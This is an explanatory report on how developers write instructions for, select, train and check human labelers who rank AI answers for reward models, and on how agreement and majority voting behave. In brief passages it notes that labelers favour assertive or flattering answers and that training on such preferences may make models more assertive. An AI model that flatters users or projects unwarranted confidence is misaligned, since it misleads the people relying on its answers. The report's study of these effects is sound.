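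*Multimodal RewardBench* (Yasunaga, Zettlemoyer and Ghazvininejad, 2025) gives figures on the effect of revising instructions, which few papers do. The researchers were building a test for reward models that judge answers about images. They paid experts $250 an hour to mark each answer as correct or not and to say which of two answers was better, with three experts judging each item. In pilot rounds, some experts flagged points that nobody could settle, such as whether the liquid on a garage floor was water or oil. The researchers then asked them to look only for major errors, including major omissions, and listed the kinds of error that mattered: mistakes about the image, in the reasoning and about facts.

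The share of answers on which all three experts agreed about correctness rose from 61% to 75%. When three people split two to one on a yes-or-no question, one of the three pairs still agrees, so average agreement between two experts rose from about 74% to about 83%. The share of comparisons without disagreement rose from 63% to 75%.

Clearer instructions surely account for some of this improvement, but the revision also changed the question. It replaced "Is this answer correct?" with "Does this answer contain a major error or omission?", so the experts no longer had to agree on whether a small error made an answer incorrect. Those who cared about small errors had not changed their minds. Practice or easier items may also have contributed, since Yasunaga and colleagues do not report how many items the pilot rounds covered, and no second group kept the old instructions.

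Their final text also mistakenly defines a "reasoning error", which it lists among the major errors, as fully addressing the question with accurate reasoning and a consistent final answer, which describes a good answer. The experts evidently understood what was meant, since agreement was high. A high agreement rate therefore cannot show whether the written instructions are right, because people may be agreeing on what they think the author intended.

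Developers cannot rely on labelers to report confusion. All 19 InstructGPT labelers who answered an anonymous survey agreed that the instructions made their task clear, 11 of them strongly. Yet the project's training labelers still chose different completions in about 27% of comparisons.

Criteria can be too detailed as well as too vague. In *Omni-Reward*, Jin, Yuan and colleagues (2025) had annotators write their own criteria for each pair of answers. One criterion was that an answer about a neighbor's wifi password should discourage unethical behavior and suggest nothing illegal. A text pair could have up to six criteria, and the winning answer could differ between them. The researchers removed 23% of their samples because the criterion was too vague or too specific, and another 15% because the three annotators could not agree on a winner.

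A vague criterion such as "the better response" leaves each annotator to decide what it means, while an overly specific one may fit only one answer, so using it amounts to choosing the winner in advance. Even after samples with these problems were removed, the annotators failed to agree on 15 of every 77 that remained, or about one in five. All three were doctoral students in computer science who had co-written the paper, which should have made agreement easier. Jin and colleagues argue that explicit criteria limit the influence of culture and personal interpretation. That seems plausible, but three people with similar backgrounds are not enough to test it.

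### Asking for a personal view or for a rule

Revision of this kind assumes that disagreement is a fault. Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues (2021), in *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks*, argue that whether it is one depends on what the data is for. With prescriptive instructions, the developer writes down one view, and labelers apply it whether or not they share it. A social media company needs such data to enforce its content policy. With descriptive instructions, the developer asks labelers for their own views, as in a survey, to learn how those views differ.

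Röttger and colleagues randomly divided 60 people into three groups of 20 and had each group label the same 200 Twitter posts as hateful or not. The descriptive group answered the question "Do you personally feel this post is hateful?" The prescriptive group answered "Does this post meet the criteria for hate speech?" and received detailed guidelines. The control group answered the same question as the prescriptive group but received only a short definition of hate speech.

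| Group | Average agreement | Chance-corrected agreement (Fleiss' kappa) |
|---|---|---|
| Descriptive: personal view | 73.90% | 0.20 |
| Prescriptive: detailed guidelines | 93.72% | 0.78 |
| Control: short definition | 72.50% | 0.15 |

The two columns differ so much because one label was much more common than the other. In the descriptive group, people labeling at random, but using each label as often as the group did, would have agreed on about 67% of posts. The group's actual agreement was between six and seven percentage points higher, or 0.20 of the possible 33-point gain.

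Because people were assigned at random, the three groups should have had similar abilities and opinions. The low agreement in the descriptive group was therefore not simply due to careless or incapable people, since similar people labeled the same posts consistently when they had detailed rules. The control group agreed about as little as the descriptive group, and the posts it disagreed about were not systematically different. Its question sounded like a question about a rule, but the short definition left most of the rule unstated, and people appear to have filled the gap with their own views.

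In the descriptive group, the low figure is roughly what the researchers wanted to measure, but in the control group, a developer who thought the rule was clear would take the same figure as a sign of poor work. A labeler told only to "rank these by helpfulness" is in much the same position as the control group.

Labelers in the prescriptive group were applying the researchers' view of hate speech, so their high agreement does not show that their own views had converged. The experiment also used a yes-or-no question about short posts, and detailed rules may raise agreement less when labelers must weigh several competing qualities to produce a ranking.

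Each approach also limits what a developer can learn afterward. Röttger and colleagues write that disagreement under prescriptive instructions is a call to action, because either someone applied the guidelines wrongly or the guidelines were inadequate. Descriptive instructions don't specify a right answer, so the developer cannot easily tell a real difference of opinion from a mistake. A developer who wants labelers' own opinions may still need to give clear instructions about everything else, such as what the task is, which answer is on which side, and what the scale means.

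Anthropic's 2022 guidance was close to the descriptive end. Anthropic named helpfulness and harmlessness as the criteria but largely let crowdworkers decide what the words meant, hoping that variety and the "wisdom of the crowd" would make the data as useful as a smaller, more closely checked dataset. For the harmlessness data, workers were counterintuitively asked to provoke the model and then pick the *more* harmful of two responses, so anyone who overlooked the word "more" would have produced the opposite of the intended label.

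Anthropic's researchers agreed with their crowdworkers only about 63% of the time, less than in OpenAI's projects. The workers, conversations and models also differed, so Anthropic's short guidance may not explain the lower agreement. The researchers' judgments also may not have been the right standard if Anthropic wanted the crowdworkers' own ideas of helpfulness.

Kirk and colleagues found that projects often mix the two approaches without saying so. Their example is a 2019 paper by Ziegler and colleagues on training models with human preferences. On a single page, it calls summary quality subjective and treats disagreement about it as noise that one might hope to average away. Kirk and colleagues ask developers to state which approach they mean. The statement is more useful if it is written before collection starts, because afterward it is tempting to call high agreement a success and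 low agreement a sign of diversity.

### Agreement that stays inside one group

Detailed rules can lead people to agree on a meaning that outsiders would not recognize. Lee, DeLucia and colleagues (2023), in *Common Law Annotations*, tested this with six pairs of researchers. All the pairs began with the same one-line definitions of appropriateness, information content and human-likeness, and rated chatbot replies on each quality from 1 to 5. After each round, each pair discussed their disagreements and worked out rules for difficult cases, as judges build up common law from precedents. Different pairs did not talk to each other.

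Two of the groups rated the same 50 replies repeatedly, in a new order each time, until their average kappa reached 0.7, and then repeated the process with 50 new replies. Both succeeded, though agreement fell whenever they moved to new replies. The other four groups got new replies after every discussion, and none reached 0.7. Rating the same replies again may have helped people settle their rules, but they may also have remembered their earlier decisions.

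Agreement was lower between members of different groups than within a group because the groups' written guidelines defined the criteria differently. Group 1 judged information content by how specific a reply was, while Group 2 judged it by length and factual correctness. For human-likeness, Groups 3 and 6 judged the reply without considering the conversation, so a reply that repeated an earlier line could score high. Groups 4 and 5 considered the conversation and gave such a reply a low score. Appropriateness caused less disagreement, since every group took it to mean roughly that the reply made sense in context.

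Lee and colleagues then gave each group's guidelines to crowdworkers who had agreed well with the researchers in a trial. The results for the two groups that had reached 0.7 were as follows.

| Crowdworkers' agreement (kappa) | Appropriateness | Information content | Human-likeness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both used Group 1's guidelines | 0.37 | 0.09 | 0.19 |
| Both used Group 2's guidelines | 0.58 | 0.20 | 0.30 |
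| One used each | 0.37 | 0.13 | 0.09 |

Crowdworkers with different guidelines agreed less on human-likeness than those with the same ones, as was also true of the researchers. The result for information content is less clear, because people who shared Group 1's guidelines hardly agreed at all. Averaged over the other four groups, kappa was 0.31 with the same guidelines and 0.22 with different ones.

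The low agreement among crowdworkers who used the same guidelines may be the more important result. Two researchers agreed well after discussing their cases for hours, but people who only read the rules they wrote did not. Some crowdworkers may have become careless over the longer task, but the written rules probably left out part of what the researchers had agreed on.

This matters to any developer who buys rankings from two vendors or adds new labelers halfway through a project. Each team may have settled on its own meaning of "helpful" by discussing hard cases. If the teams are in different countries, the difference between their rankings will look cultural. Before concluding that it is, the developer should compare the rules each team has been using, including any that exist only in a chat room. Lee and colleagues recommend recording the discussions in which people settle such rules.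 Their study used ratings rather than rankings, and the group members all co-wrote the paper, but there is no obvious reason why rankings would not be affected in the same way.

### Examples that labelers copy

Examples can make a definition clearer, as the email to Socrates did, but labelers may learn more from them than the developer intended. *Don't Blame the Annotator* (Parmar, Mishra and colleagues, 2022) examined the instructions for 14 datasets used to test language understanding, for which people had written test questions after reading samples. On average, about 73% of a dataset's sample questions followed the same pattern of words, and so did about 61% of the questions people then wrote.

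In a dataset about how long events last, every sample question contained "how long", and so did 87.6% of the questions in the test set, although people could have asked "for how much time" or "what is the duration of". In a dataset about tracking who or what a text refers to, about 36% of the sample questions began with "What is the name", and the share rose to about 59% in the finished data.

To test whether these were just the natural ways to ask, Parmar and colleagues compared questions written with and without sample questions for these two datasets. The dominant pattern was substantially less frequent without samples, so the samples were at least partly responsible. More samples did not necessarily help, since the five datasets in which people exaggerated the pattern had relatively many of them.

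These people were writing questions, and labelers who choose between two finished texts have less to imitate. The danger in a ranking task is probably that labelers copy a reason for choosing. If the better answer in every sample comparison is longer or has bullet points, they may conclude that the developer prefers such answers. They would then agree with each other for a reason that appears nowhere in the definition, and the problem would not show up in the agreement rate.

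Parmar and colleagues suggest showing each person a different random selection from a large and varied pool of examples, and checking the incoming data for patterns from the instructions. For rankings, a developer could pair an example in which a long answer wins because the user needed the detail with one in which a short answer wins because the user needed a quick fact. Explaining each choice should also help, though nobody in these studies tested that. Showing people different examples may cause some of the disagreement between them, so the developer should record which examples each person saw, as well as the order of the answers on the screen.

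### Deciding what to leave open

Some companies connect their labeling instructions to a general statement of how their models should behave. Google defined safety for LaMDA, a chatbot it described in 2022, using objectives derived from its published AI Principles. OpenAI gave the people who reviewed ChatGPT's answers detailed guidelines on political bias and controversial subjects, with difficult cases and examples of good answers. Kirk and colleagues classify both as prescriptive, but point out that Google also appealed to its raters' common sense.

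Such an appeal is hard to avoid, because a principle like "be respectful" has to cover millions of conversations, and the labeler is often the first person to decide what it means in one of them. Longer guidelines leave less to interpret, but they still leave some. Röttger and colleagues note that even extensive legal definitions of hate speech leave room for interpretation, and that a leaked set of guidelines for Facebook's moderators ran to 300 pages. Labelers need time to learn and consult long guidelines, which makes each judgment more expensive, and they may stop consulting them.

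A written rule has one advantage over a labeler's unspoken one: if the company publishes it, outsiders can read it and object. If OpenAI had published only the finished InstructGPT models, outsiders could not have known that labelers had put helpfulness above truth while producing the training data.

For most preference rankings, the instructions can sensibly prescribe what the developer has already decided and ask for the labeler's personal view on the rest. The developer of a general chatbot has presumably decided that false statements about tenancy law are bad, and gains nothing by letting each labeler decide how much they matter. The developer may have no view on whether an answer about a wine stain should take one line or five. The instructions can read, "Rank a false answer below a true one. If both are true, choose the one you would rather receive." Röttger and colleagues prefer to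 keep these two approaches separate, but here the first sentence applies the developer's decision and the second asks for a personal preference, which makes a disagreement about two true answers much easier to interpret.

Letting labelers mark the judgments that the instructions did not settle would also help. OpenAI told its labelers several times to use their best judgment, but a ranking alone does not record when they had to. If labelers could tick a box in those cases, the developer could see which rule was missing, or that labelers had confidently applied the same rule to the same pair and reached opposite results.

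## Selecting, training and checking labelers

Good instructions are of little use if labelers cannot or do not follow them, so developers test candidates, train them on practice material and keep checking their work. Most of these checks measure how often a labeler agrees with the researchers or with other labelers. Low agreement can come from carelessness or confusion, but also from different tastes.

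### Screening candidates

OpenAI found the InstructGPT labelers through Upwork, a freelancing platform, and Scale AI, a company that supplies training data. Some prompts were likely to be sensitive, so Ouyang and colleagues used four measures to find people who noticed such content and responded to it well.

| Measure | What the candidate did | Soft cutoff |
|---|---|---|
| Flagging | Marked text that could cause strong negative feelings, such as toxic, sexual or political content | 75% agreement with the researchers |
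| Ranking | Ranked several completions of customers' prompts by overall quality | 75% agreement with the researchers |
| Writing | Answered sensitive prompts that called for nuance | Average score of 6 out of 7 |
| Self-assessment | Named the topics and cultural groups for which they felt able to identify sensitive speech | None |

OpenAI included the self-assessment because it wanted a team that could recognize offensive text about many groups, but it could not legally choose contractors by demographic criteria. The self-assessment had no correct answers, so the researchers used their judgment to make the final selection, working from anonymized results and treating the cutoffs as guides.

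Keeping the cutoffs soft was sensible, because a short test is imprecise. On a ranking test with 50 comparisons, a candidate who would agree with the researchers 80% of the time in the long run has about a one-in-five chance of scoring below 75%, and a candidate with a long-run rate of 70% has about the same chance of passing. With 200 comparisons, those chances fall to about 3% and 7%. The answer key is uncertain too. In OpenAI's earlier project on summaries, researchers agreed with each other only about 73% of the time, so a researcher tested against a colleague's answers could easily have failed. The test also favors candidates who share the researchers' tastes, which can make the team less diverse.

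In 2022, Anthropic selected workers mainly by how sophisticated and varied their conversations with its models were. It invited workers with a "master" qualification on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's crowdsourcing site, to chat with the models, then reviewed the 20 or so most prolific, who had produced about 80% of the data. Anthropic conjectured that people who wrote well would also be better judges of answers, and their writing was easier to check than their choices. This approach does not reward agreement with the researchers, but it depends on a link between writing and judgment that Anthropic had not tested. It would also work less well today, because candidates can have a chatbot write their side of the conversation.

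Some companies now use AI for the interview as well. 凤凰网's *他们的新工作，是教AI取代自己* (2026), the Chinese version of a feature by The Verge and New York Magazine, follows a contractor given the pseudonym Katya. She applied to Mercor, a company that hires professionals to produce training data, and an AI interviewer asked her specific questions about her résumé. To take the job, she had to sign a contract, agree to a background check and install monitoring software. Neither the interview nor these requirements test how well someone ranks answers.

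### Training and feedback

Stiennon and colleagues first tried the task themselves, then gave new labelers for the 2020 summary project paid training on a shared set of comparisons. On some comparisons, labelers immediately learned which summary the researchers had chosen and why. Labelers stayed on if they met minimum levels of speed and agreement with the researchers.

In the main phase, each comparison usually had only one labeler, but about 10–20% of each labeler's questions came from a shared pool. The researchers used these shared questions to measure quality crudely and to show labelers where they had disagreed. They also ran a chat room for difficult comparisons, held office hours and sometimes discussed disagreements on a video call. Occasionally they judged comparisons themselves again to see how closely each labeler's judgments matched theirs.

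Labelers recorded their confidence on a nine-point scale. Because people use the scale differently, the researchers estimated the confidence level above which each labeler agreed with them 80% of the time. When choosing between reward models, the researchers tested the models only on comparisons above the labeler's threshold.

On the summaries that researchers had judged most often, labelers agreed with researchers 77% of the time, and researchers agreed with each other 73% of the time. The margins of error overlap, but the labelers had evidently learned to apply the researchers' standard about as consistently as the researchers did. When researchers discussed the cases together, their agreement rose to about 95%. Some researchers had probably missed an error that a colleague pointed out, and others may have given up a preference to agree.

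Feedback can correct a labeler who overlooked a false statement, but it can also teach a labeler who likes short summaries to stop choosing them. To avoid suppressing such preferences, a developer could give feedback only on cases that the instructions settle, and store each labeler's first choice alongside any revised one.

Stiennon and colleagues had labelers write down what they took each summary to mean before reading the original post, which exposed ambiguities they might not have noticed after reading it. OpenAI's current contractors do something similar with prompts. In *Inside ‘Project Lily’*, Cox (2026) reported for the news site 404 Media that hundreds of contractors read real ChatGPT users' prompts, summarize what they believe each user wants, and then rate and critique a set of answers. One of their instruction guides says the style should be "clear, natural and appropriately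 warm".

The summary of the user's request could help a developer find out why two labelers disagree. In the wine stain example, one labeler might write "wants to know how to clean a shirt at home" and another "is at a restaurant and needs a quick fix". If they rank answers A and B in opposite orders, the likely reason is that they read the prompt differently. A difference in taste would be more likely if their summaries matched. The contractors sometimes also see an overview of what the user has used ChatGPT for and where the user may live. This can help them interpret the request, but it reduces the user's privacy.

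### Test questions and drift

Many projects mix in test questions whose answers the researchers already know, but such questions are hard to find when the task is subjective. In *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025) had crowdworkers mark the themes in quotes from community discussions, including some about Covid vaccines in New York. They first gave 19 of the New York quotes to 15 people and chose as test questions four judgments on which 13 or 14 of them agreed. Each later worker on the New York quotes received two of these test questions among 20 other quotes. The failure rate was 11.6%.

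Honest disagreement would produce about this many failures, because between 7% and 13% of the people in the first round had also disagreed with the majority on these questions. It would therefore be unfair to dismiss someone as careless for a single wrong answer. A longer record is much more informative. If a careful labeler fails one test question in ten, the chance of failing at least five out of twenty is about 4%. For someone who chooses at random between two answers, the chance is more than 99%.

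Labelers' standards can also drift as they gain experience or as new people join. To detect this, Stiennon and colleagues included comparisons between a summary from their baseline model and the poster's own summary in most batches. A change in how often labelers preferred the model's summary would probably have meant that their standards had changed, but the rate stayed roughly constant.

A steady average is only partial evidence, since one labeler may become stricter while another becomes more lenient. The check also covers only qualities on which the two kinds of summary differ. If they are about equally long, it will miss a growing preference for length. Separate figures for each labeler would reveal changes that cancel out in the average, and would show whether a change came from existing labelers or new ones. Anthropic's pool of workers changed during its 2022 project, and it warned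 that this made it harder to measure how much its models had improved.

### Pay and time

A labeler who has to hurry may not read every completion. Reading four 300-word completions once takes five minutes at 240 words a minute, so a labeler with a four-minute limit has to skim. Skimming may lower agreement by adding mistakes, but it may also raise agreement if labelers all judge by the same visible features, such as length and headings.

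Time limits of this kind appear to be common. *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine*, a report by AWU-CWA and TechEquity, covers several kinds of data work and draws on 15 interviews and a survey of 160 data workers in the United States. More than half of the workers who had an estimated time for each task felt that it was often too short to do the task accurately. Of all respondents, 87% said they regularly received tasks they weren't adequately trained to do. Median pay was $15 an hour, and only 30% of respondents were paid for time when no tasks were available.

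AWU-CWA is a union that wants better terms for these workers, and people with complaints may be more likely to answer its survey. OpenAI's survey of its InstructGPT labelers was much more positive, with 17 of 19 agreeing that their pay was fair, but they were answering their employer. Neither survey measured the accuracy of the work. Anthropic's experience is a little closer to evidence on accuracy. It found it easier to encourage very good conversations on Upwork, where it could easily pay by the hour, while workers on Mechanical Turk produced data faster. The two platforms also attract different people, so hourly pay may not be the reason. Stiennon and colleagues also paid by the hour rather than by the comparison.

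Insecure work gives people another reason to hurry. Katya's first project for Mercor stopped two days after she started, and the company later canceled it. Her next job was to rate conversations between users and a chatbot on qualities such as tone. The introductory call took place on a Sunday evening, 45 minutes after she was due to sign the contract. Worried that this work would disappear too, she kept going until she had to sleep. This is one person's account, but few people judge tone well when they are tired and worried.

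The union's report also criticizes unclear evaluation metrics. Labelers who don't know how reviewers score their work may try to guess what the reviewers like. If several labelers guess that reviewers like long answers, their agreement is as misleading as that of labelers who copy the sample comparisons. Labelers have less need to guess when reviewers explain the score, as Stiennon and colleagues did when they told trainees why they had chosen a summary.

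### Planned help from AI

Some developers let labelers use AI under set rules. For *Skywork-Reward-V2*, Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025) built a large collection of comparisons for training reward models. Their annotators, fewer than 20 people, could consult search engines and chatbots but could not leave the whole decision to a model. They had to check facts with a search engine, and for programming tasks they had a language model run the code.

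The researchers later used four methods to relabel comparisons that these annotators had already judged. The table gives the share of new labels that matched the annotators' original labels. Pairs are "objective" if their labels should cause no controversy, typically because the answer depends on facts, mathematics or code, and "subjective" if people might dispute the labels.

| Method | Objective | Subjective |
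|---|---|---|
| AI models alone | 75% | 63% |
| People without AI tools | 81% | 76% |
| AI models and people together | 87% | 77% |
| AI models and people together, with similar labeled examples for the models | 93% | 84% |

A match with the reference does not prove that a label is correct. The annotators had AI tools when they made the reference labels, so people without those tools would probably match less often even if their judgment was equally good. The models in the best method also received up to eight similar comparisons from the reference set, with the annotators' labels, so they could learn the annotators' habits. Without these examples, combining people with models made almost no difference on subjective pairs (77% against 76%). Annotators had also discarded pairs they could not decide, so all the figures may be higher than they would be on ordinary prompts.

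A second experiment by Liu and colleagues is more convincing because it did not depend on matching the reference. The same annotators labeled three similar sets of comparisons under different conditions, and the researchers trained a reward model on each set. The starting model's average benchmark score was 71.0. It rose to 71.4 with labels from annotators who saw only the conversation and the two answers, to 72.1 when they also had an AI model's notes on what a good answer needed, and to 74.2 when they could also use search engines and chatbots. However, the researchers noticed that many benchmark pairs had a clear winner, so the result is good evidence for letting labelers check facts with AI but weak evidence for letting them use it on questions of taste.

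On subjective tasks, AI suggestions can replace the labeler's own view. In an experiment by Schroeder and colleagues, some of the 410 workers labeled quotes unaided, while others saw labels suggested by the older models GPT-4 or Llama 3.1. Five people labeled each New York quote. Without suggestions, a majority chose about 40% of the labels that GPT-4 would have suggested. When workers saw GPT-4's suggestions, a majority chose between 81% and 87% of them, whether or not workers knew that they came from an AI. The number of quotes labeled with the theme "basing decisions on data" rose from 4 to 19. The suggestions did not save time, but workers who saw them felt more confident.

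The suggestions also made GPT-4 look more accurate. On a scale where 1 is perfect, it scored 0.47 against the labels of unaided workers and 0.79 against those of workers who had seen its suggestions. Agreement between workers also rises when they all see the same suggestion. A developer who shows labelers an AI model's preferred ranking may therefore mistake its influence for shared preferences. It seems safer to have labelers rank the completions, check any disputed facts and then rank them again, and to store both rankings.

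### Covert AI use, carelessness and sabotage

Labelers who secretly use AI may be just as strongly influenced, and the developer has no record of it. Cox (2026) reported in *People Training OpenAI's AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI* that several contractors working on OpenAI's models had lost their jobs for doing this. One contractor said it was the fastest way to be removed and that "tons" of people, among thousands, had been caught. Another admitted using AI and said they needed "a little boost" in joyless work. Mercor, which employed two of the contractors Cox interviewed, said its contracts forbid the use of language models and that it immediately removes anyone it confirms has used one.

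It is hard to say how common AI use is among crowdworkers. *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?* (Velutharambath, Falk and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 155 researchers. Of the 100 who had collected written answers from crowdworkers, 44 had noticed AI use. The share was 60% among those with more than five years' experience, which suggests that less experienced researchers may have missed it. The most common signs were an AI-like writing style and unusually fast work, each mentioned by 28 of the 44.

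OpenAI contractors who review others' work look for similar signs, including repeated words, AI-style punctuation and very fast completion. An internal document tells them to judge the overall pattern rather than a single clue, and not to use AI detectors, which it calls unreliable. They must not tell anyone they suspect why, because that would make AI use easier to hide.

Most of these signs appear in written critiques. A ranking such as A, B, C, D has no writing style, and a fast one may come from a labeler trying to meet a time limit. *Evaluating LLM-corrupted Crowdsourcing Data Without Ground Truth* (Zhang, Pang and colleagues, 2025) proposes a check that uses only the choices. The developer has an AI model judge the same pairs, then groups the pairs by the model's choice. Within each group, the developer calculates how often a labeler matches a colleague on the same pair, and subtracts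 how often the labeler's choice on one pair matches the colleague's choice on a different pair.

The following invented example takes the pairs on which the AI chose answer A. A careful colleague chose A on 70% of them.

| Labeler | Matches on the same pair | Matches on different pairs | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reads carefully and has similar tastes | 80% | 58% | +0.22 |
| Copies the AI and always chooses A | 70% | 70% | 0 |
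| Chooses at random | 50% | 50% | 0 |
| Works out the better answer and picks the other | 20% | 42% | −0.22 |

The labeler who copies the AI often gives the same answer as the colleague, but their answers match no more often on the same pair than on different pairs, so the score is zero. A simple agreement rate would have made this labeler look much better than someone choosing at random.

The check works best if the developer uses the same model that the labeler copied from. Zhang and colleagues tested it with simulated cheaters, and they expect it to work much less well against people who read the answers and then decide when to follow the AI. It also assumes that all labelers are trying to find the same right answer. A careful labeler who likes brief answers could score zero or less among people who like detailed ones, as a cheat or a saboteur would. A low score is therefore a reason to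 read the labeler's explanations before drawing a conclusion.

Labelers sometimes sabotage their ratings. A contractor who had worked for various AI companies told Cox that they either chose at random without paying attention or deliberately picked the worst answer. The contractor was unsure how much difference this made, since hundreds of other people were rating too.

In the earlier example, three in four people prefer answer A, and the best-fitting gap between the reward model's scores is 1.10. If 2% of the labels come from people who reverse their real choice, the share for A falls from 75% to 74% and the gap falls to about 1.05. If those labels are random instead, the gap falls to about 1.07. The harm is small if the bad labels are spread evenly, but one saboteur who labels most of the prompts on a rare topic could reverse what the model learns about it. A majority vote would protect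 against this, but most comparisons in the InstructGPT project had only one labeler.

### Deciding whom to dismiss

Stiennon and colleagues kept good labelers for the whole project and dismissed those who performed worst. But excluding data from labelers with low agreement did not make their reward model more accurate, and most of their other attempts to filter the data made the model worse. Even on the most difficult comparisons, the least proficient labelers agreed with the researchers about 65% of the time, compared with 50% for random choices, so their labels still contained some information. It may therefore make sense to dismiss a labeler but keep their earlier work.

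Dismissing contractors for suspected AI use carries a greater risk of error. Suppose 5% of 10,000 contractors secretly use AI, and reviewers suspect 80% of them and 5% of the honest ones. The reviewers will then suspect 400 people who used AI and 475 who did not. One contractor told Cox that when colleagues post an example and ask whether it is AI, the answer is usually yes, but those colleagues rely on the same kinds of clues. Suspected contractors cannot easily defend themselves if reviewers are not allowed to give their reasons. In a video call, like those Stiennon and colleagues held about disagreements, contractors could explain a few of their rankings without the reviewers revealing the clues.

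## Giving the same completions to several labelers and measuring agreement

To measure how much labelers agree, a developer has to give some completion sets to more than one person. The number of people who independently judge the same set is called the overlap. Multiple judgments also let the developer see where people disagree and form a consensus label, which is often more reliable than one person's label. But each repeat judgment takes labeler time that could have gone to a new set.

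### What a majority of three adds

Suppose that a comparison has a right answer, that each labeler finds it with probability p, and that labelers make their mistakes independently. All three labelers are right with probability p³. Exactly two are right with probability 3p²(1 − p), because any one of the three could be the one who is wrong. A majority is right in both cases, so its accuracy is

p³ + 3p²(1 − p) = 3p² − 2p³

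If each labeler is right 72% of the time and their errors are independent, a majority of three is right about 81% of the time and a majority of five about 86%. The Marquis de Condorcet made this argument about juries in 1785. It also implies that a majority is less accurate than a single labeler when each labeler is right less than half the time. If each is right 40% of the time, a majority of three is right 35% of the time.

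Stiennon and colleagues could check the effect on their summaries because several labelers had judged some of the same comparisons. A single labeler agreed with the researchers 72% of the time, and the most common answer among three labelers did so 77% of the time. This five-point gain is smaller than the nine points the formula predicts. The table gives three possible reasons, with invented numbers that roughly reproduce the observed result.

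| Assumption | One labeler matches the researcher | Majority of three | Unlimited labelers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent mistakes, researcher always right | 72% | 81% | 100% |
| Researcher right 84% of the time, labelers 82% | 72% | 78% | 84% |
| Labelers right on 90% of easy pairs and 54% of hard ones, half of each | 72% | 77% | 100%, but very slowly |
| All labelers wrong on the same fifth of pairs, and right 90% of the time on the rest | 72% | 78% | 80% |

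The 84% in the second row is calculated from the researchers' 73% agreement with each other. Two researchers agree when both are right or both are wrong, so if each is right with probability q, then q² + (1 − q)² = 0.73 and q is about 0.84. A labeler who matches such a researcher 72% of the time must be right about 82% of the time, and a majority of three about 92% of the time. The majority's labels would then be right much more often than they match the researcher's, because many of the mismatches would be the researcher's mistakes.

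Two other figures fit this explanation. If it is right, labelers should agree with each other 71% of the time, and they agreed 72% of the time. A group of labelers, however large, should match a single researcher at most about 84% of the time, and groups of three or more matched researchers 84% of the time on the summaries that researchers had judged most often. The margins of error are three or four points, so hard pairs and shared mistakes may also have contributed.

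Some pairs were hard to judge. Stiennon and colleagues published one on which seven labelers split four to three. The post was by a woman who dreaded shopping for a wedding dress without her mother and was having trouble with her bridal party. One summary mentioned both problems but wrongly described her as unsure whether to try on dresses. The other was accurate but covered only her fear of crying in front of her future mother-in-law. Four labelers chose the inaccurate summary, which is defensible, since their instructions ranked the essence of a post above accuracy. A majority of three labelers drawn at random from those seven would have chosen it 63% of the time, so a consensus label from three people would have been little better than a coin toss.

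A developer can tell these explanations apart by having about nine labelers judge the same sample of comparisons. The researchers should first discuss their own answers with each other, since doing so raised their agreement to about 95% in the summary project. The labelers will then split close to five to four on hard pairs, and will vote almost unanimously against the researchers on pairs where they share a mistake.

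The formula also treats labelers as interchangeable. *Analyzing Dataset Annotation Quality Management in the Wild* (2023) points out that majority voting assumes equally reliable annotators who make errors at random, but real annotators may be biased, careless or even hostile. Other methods give more weight to more reliable annotators. In *The Majority Vote Paradigm Shift*, Purificato, Bucarelli and colleagues (2025) worked out how much annotator noise a majority vote can tolerate before another rule could recover the labels more accurately. Within those limits, majority voting is the best available method, but it can still give a wrong label when most annotators make the same mistake.

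### Tastes and mistakes that most labelers share

A majority vote removes mistakes that differ from person to person, but it strengthens any tendency that most people share. Suppose one answer is wrong but confidently worded, the other is right but hesitantly worded, and 70% of labelers prefer the wrong one because of its tone. A single labeler then picks the right answer 30% of the time, a majority of three 22% of the time, and a majority of five, which costs five times as much as a single labeler, 16% of the time.

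People seem to favor a confident tone. *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (2023) tested this with generated answers that varied in assertiveness and complexity. People preferred the more assertive answers, and assertiveness also distorted their judgment of which answers contained errors. Their overall preference scores gave too little weight to factual accuracy and consistency. The paper also found preliminary evidence that training on such scores makes models more assertive. The models it used are now old, but the experiment measured human judgment, which has probably changed less.

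The evidence on length is mixed. Stiennon and colleagues had people rate summaries of news articles from 1 to 7. The first three sentences of an article scored 6.23 on average, while the human-written reference summaries scored 5.54. The three sentences were also about 50% longer, and adjusting for length lowered their score to 5.68, so length accounted for most of the gap.

This surprised the researchers, who suspected a mistake and checked 143 of the judgments. In 20 of them, the labeler had preferred the three opening sentences by at least three points. In 13 of those 20, the reference summary had left out a key point, often because its author expected readers to have seen the headline. Ten of the reference summaries contained information not in the article. The researchers concluded that the labelers had been reasonable. Labelers who share a preference for longer text can therefore be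 responding to the content it adds, and correcting for that preference here would have discarded good judgments.

Their data also offers weak evidence that voting can strengthen a preference for longer summaries. For summaries from a model trained on human feedback, single labelers chose the longer of two summaries 56% of the time, while groups of at least three chose it 80% of the time. But the group figure comes from only about 20 comparisons, and on two of the other three kinds of summary, groups favored length slightly less than individuals did.

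Flattery could cause the same problem, especially when labelers compare answers to their own questions. If most people like to hear that their business plan is brilliant, adding more labelers will not help.

When AI judges have similar preferences, adding more of them provides little information, even if they agree closely. In *TaP* (Jin, Shen and colleagues, 2025), three doctoral students and six language models compared 300 pairs of answers in Chinese. Any two students agreed on 77–80% of the pairs, and any two models on 90–96%. The models were from 2024, and their consistency came partly from judging each pair in both orders and averaging the scores. But they may also have had similar preferences, since developers train models on similar text. A majority vote among three such models would rarely differ from the choice of any one of them.

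Agreement between labelers cannot reveal a bias they share, so a developer has to test for one directly, as in the experiment on assertiveness. One way is to write the same answer twice, once confidently and once hesitantly, and see which version labelers prefer. Another is to put a factual error in the confident version and count how many labelers still choose it. Preferring the confident version of a correct answer may be a matter of taste, but if the instructions put truth first, choosing the false version is a mistake even when every labeler does it.

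### More labelers or more completion sets

A developer who can pay for 30,000 judgments could have one person judge each of 30,000 completion sets, or three people judge each of 10,000. For simplicity, suppose each set contains two completions, and labelers are right 72% of the time and make independent mistakes.

| | 30,000 sets judged once | 10,000 sets judged three times |
|---|---|---|
| Right labels | 21,600 | about 8,090 |
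| Wrong labels | 8,400 | about 1,910 |
| Share right | 72% | 81% |

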